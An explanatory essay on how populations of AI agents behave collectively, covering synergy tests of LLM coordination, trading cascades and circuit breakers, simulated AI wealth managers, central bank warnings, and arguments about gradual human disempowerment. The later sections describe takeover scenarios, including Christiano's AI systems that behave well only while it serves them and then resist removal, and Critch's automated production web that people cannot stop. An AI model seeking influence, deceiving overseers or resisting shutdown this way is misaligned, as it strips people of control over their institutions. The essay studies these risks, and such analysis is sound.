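Other tests ignore what the agents write and look for statistical patterns in what they do. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, and the group succeeds if the picks differ. One agent's pick gives no information about success, but the two picks together determine it, which information theorists call synergy. If both agents always make the same pick and success depends only on its value, either pick alone determines success, and the information is redundant.

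The total information that two agents' choices give about an outcome is the sum of four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide redundantly, and the synergy. In the first example, the total is one bit (the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question), and all of it is synergy.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used this idea to test whether LLM agents coordinate. Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. They couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many agents there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. To hit a target of 203, for example, the agents have to settle into different roles, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten.

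One of Riedl's tests measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts that next error. A positive score indicates synergy, meaning that the group's error carries information that the agents' separate guesses don't. The test can miss synergy because it subtracts shared information once for every agent, so if ten agents' guesses all carry the same bit, it subtracts ten bits.

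Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. One contained only the rules, another gave each agent a personality, and the third also told agents to think about what the others might do. The typical score was above zero in all three. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so the test needs many comparable runs and would be of little use for one unusual day in one market.

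The instructions changed how the agents coordinated more than how well they performed. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, but agents told to think about the others developed more distinct roles, and their guesses jointly predicted the group's next error. In that condition, the guesses of three agents predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them. This suggests that most of the coordination was between pairs, although Riedl's tests could have missed patterns involving more agents. All the results come from one game.

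In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose calling a group's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome. Whether a behaviour qualifies depends on what the researcher counts as a part, which outcome they choose and how far ahead they look. A full calculation is intractable for six or more agents, so researchers have to use pairs, small subsets or summary scores.

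Synergy also differs from irreducibility. Synergy measures how much an observer gains by looking at the agents together, while irreducibility concerns how much computation a forecast takes. The two agents that succeed when their picks differ have as much synergy as possible, yet anyone who sees both picks can work out the result at once. Riedl and Rosas treat detecting synergy as separate from identifying its cause or predicting what happens next.

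### Changing one thing and running it again

Researchers can find causes by changing a message, a link or an instruction and rerunning the group. Several experiments have done something similar. Dou and colleagues disturbed a price to see how trading programs would respond, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that never changed their letter, and Cau and colleagues varied who could talk to whom.

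Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, point out that LLM groups suit this method better than human societies do, because researchers can replay an interaction with one detail changed. Replays still vary by chance. If a group ends badly in 60% of runs with a certain link and 40% without it, a researcher needs about 100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

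Influence between agents can also distort the comparison. If half the agents in a group receive a new safety instruction, their messages may change the other half too, and comparing the halves will understate the effect. Giving a whole group the same treatment, as Riedl did, avoids this but requires many groups. Researchers can't rerun a day in a real market to compare treatments.

These interventions are part of a wider "interactionist" proposal by Ferrarotti and colleagues. The name comes from a debate in psychology about whether people's behaviour depends more on their stable traits or on their situation. For an LLM agent, the traits are what training has stored in the model, and the situation is the prompt, the history and the other agents. The proposal combines causal experiments, information measures like Riedl's, a theory of how traits and situation interact, and a "sociology of machines"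 that would study agents as members of societies. It is a research programme and has no test results of its own.

Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that even identical agents can reach different collective outcomes. They are replying to the objection that models with similar training data will behave alike, leaving little for a theory of groups to explain. In the naming game, some groups of identical Claude agents settled on M and others on Q, which supports their argument. But the Llama agents' bias appeared only in their responses to particular histories, so traits and situation can't always be measured separately and added up.

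Ferrarotti and colleagues also note that what LLM agents learn from one another normally lasts only while it remains in their context, because interaction doesn't change the underlying model. This suggests testing where a convention comes from by repeatedly erasing the agents' memories and starting again. If the group returns to the same convention every time, the model or the instructions probably cause it. If the group settles on a different one, the earlier convention depended at least partly on how the agents' earlier interactions happened to go.

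### Ten traders with a known rule

Suppose ten trading agents, numbered around a circle, each hold some of an asset. Each agent watches two others and sells everything once both have sold. An observer knows this rule exactly. Then bad news makes agents 1 and 2 sell.

If each agent watches the two numbered just before it, agent 3 has seen both of its contacts sell, so it sells too. Agent 4 watches 2 and 3, so it sells next, and the selling continues until all ten have sold. If each agent instead watches its neighbour on either side, agent 3 watches 2 and 4. Agent 4 hasn't sold, so agent 3 holds. Agent 10 watches 1 and 9, and 9 hasn't sold, so agent 10 holds too, and no other agent sells.

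The agents, their rule and the number of links are the same in both cases, but one ends with ten sellers and the other with two. An observer who doesn't know the network can only say that there will be between two and ten sellers. The rule does guarantee that if the news makes just one agent sell, no other agent will follow, whatever the network.

Forecasting the fall in price requires knowing the agents' positions as well as the network. If only agents 1 and 2 sell, they might be selling 2% of the group's holdings or 80%. Anyone with the network and the positions can work out the total sale on paper in a minute. The uncertainty therefore doesn't come from irreducibility, and studying the agents' internals more closely wouldn't reduce it.

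### Explanation, forecast and responsibility

Suppose all ten agents have sold. A record of the sales and the links is then enough to explain every step. Agent 3 sold because agents 1 and 2 had, agent 4 sold because agents 2 and 3 had, and so on. This explanation only has to cover what happened, whereas a forecaster would have needed to know the links in advance and have some idea of which agents the news would affect.

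*Interpretability and Unification* (Erasmus and Brunet, 2022) defends the view that making an explanation more complex doesn't make the phenomenon less explainable. It replies to a critic who argued that this view fails for explanations that work by bringing many cases under a common pattern. For populations of agents, whether a long explanation is enough depends on what someone wants explained. A list of a million trades can account for the last price of the day, but it gives a regulator little help in understanding why crashes happen.

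It is also possible to forecast without explaining much, as El and colleagues did with their fitted rule.

One way to assign responsibility is to ask what would have happened if a particular agent had not sold. In the network where all ten sold, holding back agent 5 would have prevented six sales, its own and those of agents 6 to 10. Holding back agent 3 would have prevented eight, and holding back agent 1 or 2 would have prevented nine. The total over all the agents is 54 prevented sales, although only ten took place, so these numbers can't serve as shares of the blame. The numbers for agents 3 and 5 also differ only because of the agents' places in the network, since both followed the same rule.

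Whoever designed the network may bear more responsibility, since the other arrangement would have prevented eight of the ten sales. Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that it is difficult to assign responsibility for harm without tracing its causes, and the causes of the 2010 crash are still in dispute. Even a complete causal account would not establish what the designer could have foreseen or what duty they had to prevent the harm.

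## Can such a system be kept stable without predicting it?

In the example of the ten traders, predicting how many would sell required knowing who watched whom. But a cap on each trader's daily sales would also cap the group's total, whoever watched whom. Controlling a system can take less knowledge than predicting it, because a limit only has to cover the worst case.

### Limits that need no forecast

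A price ceiling would have stopped the two booksellers' programs from raising their prices indefinitely. If bordeebook's software had capped its price at $200, profnath's price could never have passed $199.66. The person setting the cap would not have needed to know anything about profnath's software.

The leveraged fund is harder to control, because each fall in price is *k*(*L* − 1) times the one before and *k* changes during a crash. Suppose a regulator can't measure *k* but is confident that it never exceeds 0.2. If the regulator caps leverage at 5, the multiplier can't exceed 0.8, so a 1% shock can't grow into a fall of more than 5%. With a cap of 3, the fall can't exceed about 1.7%. The regulator still doesn't know how far prices will fall on a given day, and these limits hold only if the regulator is right about *k*. If *k* reached 0.3 in a panic, the multiplier at a leverage of 5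 would be 1.2, and each fall would be larger than the last.

A badly designed limit can cause the selling it is meant to prevent. A fund that must sell whenever its leverage passes 5 has the same kind of rule as the original fund, and every 1% fall in prices forces it to sell 4% of its holdings. One remedy is to leave a gap between the leverage at which a fund must stop buying and the leverage at which it must sell. A fund with assets of 100 and debts of 80 has a leverage of 5. If it only has to sell when its leverage reaches 10, its assets can fall by 11% first.

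### Trading halts and price bands

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the afternoon. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

Price bands apply to one share at a time. For most of the day, shares in large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. These bands, which regulators approved after the 2010 crash, would have blocked that day's one-penny trades, but they don't block a steady decline. A share that loses 1% a minute is about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it could lose a third of its value in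 forty minutes without a pause.

Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued in 1991 that a halt can help when buyers hold back because they don't know what price they will get. The five-second futures pause of 2010 fits this account. But a halt doesn't remove the reason for forced sales. A fund with too much debt will still have to sell when trading resumes, unless it has found new money or a buyer during the halt.

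Trading halts can also stop related prices from moving together. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 American shares and funds. While some shares were paused, traders couldn't tell what the funds holding them were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

The market-wide breaker stopped American share trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12% and 5%, so it finished above the first threshold only on the 18th, but it never reached the next threshold, 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. The lack of a runaway fall is consistent with this, but nobody knows how those days would have gone without a halt, and the exchanges were partly judging their own rule. Three of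 the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to react to the approaching threshold.

### China in January 2016

China's market-wide breaker had thresholds that were closer together. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the new rules, the index fell past both thresholds. After the first halt, its loss grew from 5% to 7% in only a few minutes. On 7 January the index passed both thresholds within half an hour of the opening, and the market was open for only about 15 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

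Suppose an investor needs cash by the end of the day and the index is down 5%. Normally she might wait for a better price. But if the index falls another two percentage points she can't sell until tomorrow, so she sells at once, and so do others in the same position. Their sales push the index closer to the second threshold. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this danger, often called the magnet effect, in a theoretical paper in 1994, and China's regulator mentioned it when suspending the breaker. A learning program could learn by trial and error to sell early for the same reason.

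The breaker was probably not the only cause. Weak economic data, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders also gave investors reasons to sell. On 26 January, with no breaker in force, the index fell by about 6%. The rapid falls after each halt are the best evidence for the magnet effect, but prices might have fallen quickly anyway because investors were already panicking. The American thresholds are six percentage points apart instead of two, so after a first halt investors there have less reason to fear being unable to sell for the rest of the day.

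### A model of automated wealth management

Halts act on the whole market, but another option is to change the rules the agents follow. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, compared ways of doing this in a simulated stock market where AI agents manage the savings of thousands of clients. Each agent runs on one provider's model and predicts which of 20 shares will do well. It revises its target portfolio when the client talks to it and checks the client's risk every day. Half of the agents reduce all their risky holdings when prices become more volatile. Three in ten halve those holdings when the client's savings have fallen more than 15% from their peak.

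Many of the clients' views come from the same few models, which makes the population a monoculture. In Kohli's model, the average correlation between two clients' views is

(1 − *h*) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*).

Here *h*, set at 0.4, is the share of the variation in views that is specific to one client. ρ, set at 0.48, is the share of the rest that is common to all providers' models. *H* is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. One chatbot had 80.5% of worldwide use in September 2026, which gives an *H* of 0.66 and a correlation of about 0.49.

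If clients' views were independent, the average view of a million clients would hardly vary. With a correlation of 0.49, the variance of the average can't fall below 49% of one client's variance, however many clients are added. This limit, called the monoculture floor, is about the variance that two independent investors would produce. Adding providers helps only a little, because even if every client used a different one, the average view would still vary as much as that of about 3.5 independent investors.

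Kohli's liquidation multiplier, κ, describes the same forced-selling loop, in which each fall is κ times the one before. It is proportional to the share of the market that the agents manage and to the fraction of them that follow the selling rule. If κ were 0.2 when agents managed 5% of the market, it would reach 1 at 25%, and the cascade would no longer die out.

That calculation assumes that selling twice as much lowers the price twice as far. In most of the simulations, the effect on the price grows only with the square root of the amount waiting for buyers, so selling four times as much lowers the price twice as far. Each extra sale then lowers the price less than the one before, and cascades usually die out. Kohli found no runaway point with agents managing up to 15% of the market. But when he assumed that buyers withdrew more sharply in a crisis, one of three simulated markets collapsed.

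### Changing the rules or changing the models

Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the index down over five days, and defined an extreme loss as the fall that was exceeded only 1% of the time. At the current concentration of providers, this fall was about 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. He then tested several changes with agents managing 5%, using the same clients and underlying market history for each comparison.

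| Change | Effect on extreme index losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular providers | 0% (± 5) |
| Views much more specific to each client | +6% (± 3) |
| A lot of random noise added to each agent's views | +12% (± 4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (± 6) |
| A cap on agents' trading on heavy days | −35% (± 4) |
| Different risk-rule settings for each agent | −52% (± 6) |
| The last three changes together | −63% (± 4) |

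Views mostly affect which shares the agents prefer. An agent that likes one share sells others to buy it, so agents with the same views crowd into the same shares without pushing down the whole index. The risk rules push the index down because they make agents sell everything at the same time.

Suppose 100 agents all sell when volatility passes 20%. A rise from 19.9% to 20.1% makes them all sell. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 15% and 25%, the same rise makes only two sell. A sudden jump from 14% to 26% makes everyone sell in both cases, which is one reason to slow down trades as well as spread out the thresholds.

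Kohli concludes that the combined changes have no measurable cost to clients, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. In one set of robustness tests, the estimated effect on clients ranged from a loss of about 1% a year to a gain of nearly 3%, and none of the estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. The reduction in extreme losses was much more consistent, between 59% and 70% in all 14 variations.

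### How far to trust the calibration

The underlying share prices are realistic because the simulation reshuffles blocks of actual daily returns from 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. The agents' behaviour is much less certain. Kohli, an independent researcher, had no data on trading by AI wealth managers at scale, so Kohli assumed both the share of the market they manage and the proportions following each selling rule. Those proportions matter a great deal because the selling rules cause most of the extreme losses.

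The value of ρ comes from a separate simulation of LLM traders in a market with one asset. The figure for provider concentration comes from chatbot use, although wealth managers may buy models through other channels, where spending is divided more evenly among providers. Kohli's agents follow simple rules, and their views are correlated to resemble those of language models. The simulated market has no traders who anticipate the agents' sales and either buy from them or sell first.

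In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market made the index's 40% fall about 8.6 percentage points deeper. The same agents made the 2008 fall slightly shallower, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. These replays help identify which kinds of crash the agents' rules would worsen, but they can't establish the size of the effect in a market where everyone else would also have responded to the agents.

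### When different models help

The finding that diversity doesn't reduce index losses holds only when agents' views are mainly about which shares to prefer. Kohli also tested a falsely pessimistic reading of the news that lowered agents' expectations of the whole market, and in this case diversity greatly reduced the damage from one faulty model. The index fell by about 1.05% when the misreading affected only the provider with 80% of clients, but by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers.

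Provider diversity gave no protection when every provider's model misread the same news, and the index fell by about 1.2% with either arrangement. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, so counting providers can overstate how diverse the models are.

Kohli recommends both model diversity and personal advice to prevent crowding in individual shares, but his results support personal advice more strongly. More personal views reduced price distortions in individual shares by 10% to 15%. Diversifying providers reduced them by about 5% when agents acted strongly on their views, and had no clear effect otherwise. Personal views also made the extreme index losses slightly worse. Kohli's explanation is that crowding had given some shares more waiting buyers, who absorbed part of the general selling. He tested this by making price changes proportional to sales, which should have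 removed the effect, but the estimates were too uncertain to show whether it did.

Many real decisions differ from choosing between shares. In the European Central Bank's fund experiment, for example, investors chose whether to stay or leave, and a shared belief that others would leave could cause a run by itself. Using different models might help prevent a run if it led to different beliefs, but all the models could still respond to the same bad news.

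### Running the system many times

One can simulate a system before running it for real, even when nobody knows a shortcut for predicting it. A simulated market can run much faster than a real one, and a five-year run with 3,000 of Kohli's agents took about eight seconds. Each run produces one possible history, and many runs with different random draws show how often each kind of outcome occurs. If a crash happens in 1% of histories, 300 runs have about a 95% chance of including at least one. For a crash that happens once in 10,000 histories, the same chance requires about 30,000 runs. That many runs take little computation when agents follow simple rules, but a lot when the agents are LLMs, because every decision requires a call to the model.

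Simulation can also correct advice based on a simplified theory. Kohli's equations suggested that slowing down trades would control the volatility rule but would not help with the rule that reacts to losses. But in the full simulation, slower trades reduced extreme losses by 34% when all agents used the loss rule and by only 19% when they all used the volatility rule. Varying the settings reduced extreme losses by 65% under the volatility rule and had no clear effect under the loss rule. Agents were mostly reacting to volatility from outside events, which the equations had left out and slower trading couldn't change.

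Researchers can also use repeated runs to find which broad measures are worth watching. Kohli built an index from the agents' total daily trading, market volatility and an estimate of how far sales move prices. In markets he had kept aside for testing, the index measured in the first half of each simulated history accounted for 56% of the variation in extreme losses in the second half, while the concentration of providers accounted for none. But the index and the markets came from the same assumptions, so this doesn't establish that the index would work as well in a real market.

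Running a simulation more times reduces random error, but it can't correct for simulating the wrong agents. *TraderTalk* (2024), which tested LLMs as simulated human traders, notes that researchers have no agreed method for calibrating simulated agents. In the fund experiment, when the economy was fairly strong but default was possible, trial-and-error learners withdrew their money while LLM agents stayed invested. Someone who simulated the wrong kind of agent could have repeated the simulation many times and become very confident in a false forecast. Using real LLMs removes only part of this problem. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, found that LLM traders in a simulated stock market consistently followed the strategies in their instructions, so the outcome depends heavily on which strategies the researcher gives them.

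A central bank can partly avoid guessing how firms would respond to a crisis by asking them. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, described exercises in which firms report their responses over several rounds as they learn what others are doing. This takes account of the firms' private rules without requiring firms to publish them. However, managers may not know how a new AI agent would respond. Running the actual agents together would be a better test, if firms agreed to provide them.

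### What central banks have decided so far

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. On 1 April 2026, the committee found that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*. The Bank also rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, and pointed to its tests of herding, in which many agents sell together.

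Those tests became *Project Logos* (2026), a project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, which serves central banks) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It puts LLM agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Its summary includes plans to compare these agents with rule-based ones, find out what makes the LLM agents' behaviour correlated, and try ways of changing it. The comparison should help to show when simple rules can safely replace LLMs.

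In her speech on 30 June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a collapse. She presented this as a subject for research and did not propose a design. She also doubted that people could realistically approve every action an agent takes. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described the speech as a possible change of approach for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

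The design of the off switch would matter a great deal. Suppose traders want to sell 100 contracts, 30 of them through AI agents, and to buy 100, 60 of them through AI agents. Switching off only the AI agents would leave orders to sell 70 and buy 40, which could make a fall worse. Stopping all trading avoids that imbalance, but traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell first, as they may have done in China. Someone also has to decide quickly whether the models are faulty or reacting to bad news. At Knight Capital, staff trying to stop one faulty program made the firm's losses worse.

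In November 2026, Hall gave a stronger warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month, the committee still judged the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions to be limited (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The committee asked for safeguards to increase with the agents' authority, and noted that agents could cause trouble together even if each one worked as intended.

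A survey published in October 2026 by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority supports the judgement that use is limited. Business Quarter reports that 80% of firms used agents to support human decisions. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms and had broad autonomy at only 2%. These figures describe only the 105 firms that took part, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. They also count firms, not money, so they can't rule out heavy use in one important market.

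Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised similar concerns on 16 November 2026. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, he warned that reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herding, and that AI agents acting properly for ordinary bank customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards. A halt is harder to use in a bank run than on a stock exchange, because stopping withdrawals gives customers a new reason to want their money out.

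## What has this to do with a gradual loss of human influence?

Trading halts and caps on leverage work only if somebody outside the market can and wants to impose them. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose this kind of influence over their institutions step by step, as AI takes over their work there. The hypothesis covers economies, cultures and governments, far more than the trading records and simulated markets do.

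### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument in six claims. The first is that large social systems, such as markets and governments, broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees that they always will.

The second claim is that these systems stay useful to people because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, which she earns by doing work that somebody wants.

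The third claim is that both kinds of influence weaken if AI replaces this work. A strike has little force when AI can do the strikers' jobs. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and automated police don't refuse orders out of conscience. In culture, harmful ideas have tended to die out with the communities they ruined. If AI systems can also create and spread ideas, a harmful idea can survive without healthy human communities.

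The best evidence for this claim comes from governments that rely on oil revenue. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as states that depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so established institutions can survive at least some loss of dependence. Norway still taxes and employs its citizens, though, which a fully automated state would not need to do.

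The fourth claim is that AI will follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. A company that profits from addictive videos, for example, could use AI to find out what each viewer can't resist. The fifth claim is that losses in one domain speed up losses in others. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence government policy and public attitudes, and highly automated companies could do the same to protect automation.

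The sixth claim is that these losses together could leave people unable to command resources or influence what happens. In the milder version, people are richer than today but no longer decide much. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. The step from the milder version to the extreme one is the most speculative part of the argument, because governments and owners would have to let it happen.

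None of the six claims requires anyone to be surprised, or any AI system to seek power or disobey. Kulveit and colleagues stress that institutions can drift away from human interests while each AI system follows its own instructions exactly.

### Two earlier versions

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) tells a related story in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and they slowly lose the ability to get anything else, even though no AI system seeks power. For example, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than actual ones, so an AI system told to reduce reported crime might discourage people from reporting it.

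In the second part, training accidentally produces some systems that do seek influence, and they behave well as long as this is useful to them. Then a war or a natural disaster makes a few automated systems fail. Other systems fail too because these failures put them in unfamiliar conditions. This resembles a flash crash, except that capable systems with their own aims are still running afterwards and people can't get rid of them.

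AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which companies automate their management to avoid falling behind their competitors. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from human-run firms. People enjoy cheap goods for years. By the time they realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

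He then retells the story with companies automating engineers before managers, and again with the banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to keep one member away. Likewise, shutting down one company would achieve little if a competitor took its place.

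Critch's story may depend on faulty AI more than he suggests. An AI system that truly served a company's shareholders would not help use up the air they breathe, and he describes the companies' real objectives as opaque products of training. But AI systems that faithfully served different people could still produce a bad result. In a large public goods game, for example, an agent that served one player would have little reason to contribute. To avoid this, the agents would need a way to make binding agreements.

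### Where unpredictability could matter

To correct an institution, people have to foresee or notice a harm, find its cause and make a change that removes the harm. Unpredictable aggregate behaviour can hinder each of these steps.

If nobody can forecast how a population of AI systems will behave, the harm it might do is hard to foresee. Kulveit and colleagues imagine financial markets that move too fast for people to take part and laws that only AI can interpret. A fast or complex system isn't necessarily irreducible, though. A million-page tax code could have a simple overall effect that an economist can calculate, even if no citizen could read it. The number of systems also matters. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, an undated talk, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people are more likely to understand an AI system if there are fewer of them and more human work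 goes into each.

Finding a cause is difficult even with good records. Researchers still disagree about what caused the 2010 crash, although they have every E-Mini trade from that afternoon. Nobody keeps a comparable record of human influence. If a government gradually stopped responding to voters over twenty years, automation would be one possible cause among many, and researchers couldn't repeat those years without automation to see whether the result changed.

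The right remedy may also be unclear. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People then keep some influence over the economy through their spending. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the policy also makes citizens dependent on the state while the state no longer depends on them. How companies, voters and officials respond to one another would determine which effect is larger.

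### A crash and a slow drift

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control. The crash took minutes, but traders had spent years handing the market over to algorithms. Chin notes that nobody died or lost their autonomy in it. A flash crash and a gradual loss of control also differ in ways that affect whether people can recover.

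| | Flash crash | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes or hours | Probably years |
| Visibility | Prices reveal it at once | Growth and wages may look healthy |
| Who can step in | Exchanges, regulators and buyers with money | Voters, workers and officials, who are losing influence |
| Normal state to return to | Roughly the earlier prices | None that stays available |

A gradual loss of human influence could look like good news. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model of automation in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task, so someone who watched only wages would get no warning until late. Monitoring by AI may not help if the monitors share the faults of the systems they check. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that when many copies of similar models make the same mistake, an overseer may see only confident agreement.

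In 2010 the exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and buyers then returned. People could not pause a largely automated economy with so little disruption, because the work would stop too. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared large-scale delegation to having 100 billion new employees. Their employers would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could collectively prevent anyone from reversing the change. Going back would also require skills that people had stopped learning.

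The analogy fails because a crash hurts many people at once and few of them want it to continue. In a gradual loss of influence, each step gives somebody what they want, such as a cheaper service or a faster decision. Sudden harm also provokes a response, as when regulators approved price bands after the 2010 crash, so frequent small crashes might slow the loss by reminding people what they had delegated. Christiano argued, however, that a society that handles small failures well may get no larger warning before an irreversible failure.

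Chin's example, the flash crash, also doesn't match the path to disaster that Chin describes, in which AI replaces workers until people can't afford to live. That path doesn't require a sudden crash. The example fits better with a different hypothesis, in which many small harms weaken society until one shock makes it collapse.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable safety

People could lose influence through a predictable process. Suppose AI-run firms grow by 20% a year and firms that keep people in charge grow by 5%. The ratio of AI-run business to human-run business is then multiplied by 1.20/1.05, or about 1.143, each year. If AI-run firms start with a tenth of all business, they have more than half after 17 years and more than 90% after 33. The booksellers' prices followed the same kind of formula. Even if every manager knew these dates, each would still have a reason to automate, because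 firms that wait keep losing market share.

Critch relies on this kind of predictability when he argues that once people identify a pressure such as competition, they can predict that automation will spread without knowing which jobs will go first. If many paths lead to the same result, that result is a broad feature that survives coarse-graining. The more robust the process is, the less it matters whether its details are irreducible.

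Unpredictable systems can also leave people in charge. Nobody can forecast next month's storms, but governments build flood defences and farmers buy insurance. Weather can ruin a harvest, but it doesn't replace the farmer or make the government less dependent on taxpayers. Weather is hard to forecast mainly because it is chaotic, so Rule 110 is a better example. A city could let a computer running Rule 110 choose the colours of the lights on its town hall. Even if nobody could predict the colours, anyone with access to the switch could turn the lights off.

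Irreducibility is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for disempowerment. It could still make disempowerment harder to reverse, because people would have to learn from experience. Suppose a government has three possible policies and must try each for ten years to find out whether it works. If it tries them in turn and all three fail, thirty years have passed, and the AI-run firms in the example have grown from 10% of business to about 86%. A reliable shortcut for predicting the results would have let the government reject all three at the start. But missing data or a poor theory of the economy would cause the same delay, so a slow response is not evidence that the economy is irreducible.

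### Wolfram on living with irreducible AI

Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the term, gives irreducibility a much larger role. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), he calls it the most important idea for understanding many questions about the future roles of people and AIs. If an AI system or its surroundings are irreducible, he argues, no set of rules can guarantee that the system will never do anything bad. People could remove all surprises only by limiting the system to reducible behaviour, which would mean giving up much of what computation can do. Looking inside the system wouldn't always help, because there may be no short explanation of why it did something.

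The claim about guarantees is too strong if it covers every kind of bad outcome. An enforced cap on sales, for example, holds however complicated the trading becomes. "Never do anything bad" is harder to guarantee, partly because nobody can define it precisely. Wolfram himself says that every irreducible system contains endless "pockets" of reducibility, which are particular features that people can predict. Safety depends on whether the harms people care about fall inside those pockets, and we can't tell from his general argument whether they do.

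He is fairly relaxed about coexistence because people already live among natural systems that he considers irreducible, and use the parts that suit them. For example, a donkey is very complicated inside, but people discovered that it could pull a cart. He also thinks that an AI system can pursue a goal, but that people have to decide which goals are meaningful to them. He thinks inventions and discoveries will never run out, though he accepts that people may not care about what remains to be found.

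The donkey's owner is in charge partly because the donkey can't run the farm. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about AI that could do the owner's job too. People might keep choosing goals but lack the money, votes or bargaining power to get anyone to pursue them. Wolfram's argument gives a reason to think people will still have something to contribute, but it doesn't explain why institutions would continue to need it.

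Wolfram also doubted that ChatGPT's own calculations were irreducible. He considered them too shallow because data passes through the network only once for each piece of text, although he suspected that feeding the text back in could in principle allow any computation. His warning therefore applies better to agents that run for a long time, or to many interacting agents, than to one short reply.

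### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the most detailed sociological criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. He expects people who lose work or status to organise, and those who depend on AI companies to organise against those companies. He also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union, for example, may cushion job losses better than the United States, so he doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it.

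The first charge isn't quite fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider regulation, redistribution and cultural resistance, but argue that these could fail or make people dependent on another institution. They also expect competition to put countries that hold back at a disadvantage. They say much less about organised conflict, mainly that AI surveillance could help governments stop protests before they grow. But people might lose their jobs and start protesting before governments have such surveillance.

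Jedlička's historical examples show that resistance is likely but not that it succeeds. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He acknowledges that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. He thinks today's workers may be better placed to succeed because many of those affected are highly skilled professionals. He cites the strikes in which workers in creative industries demanded rules on AI.

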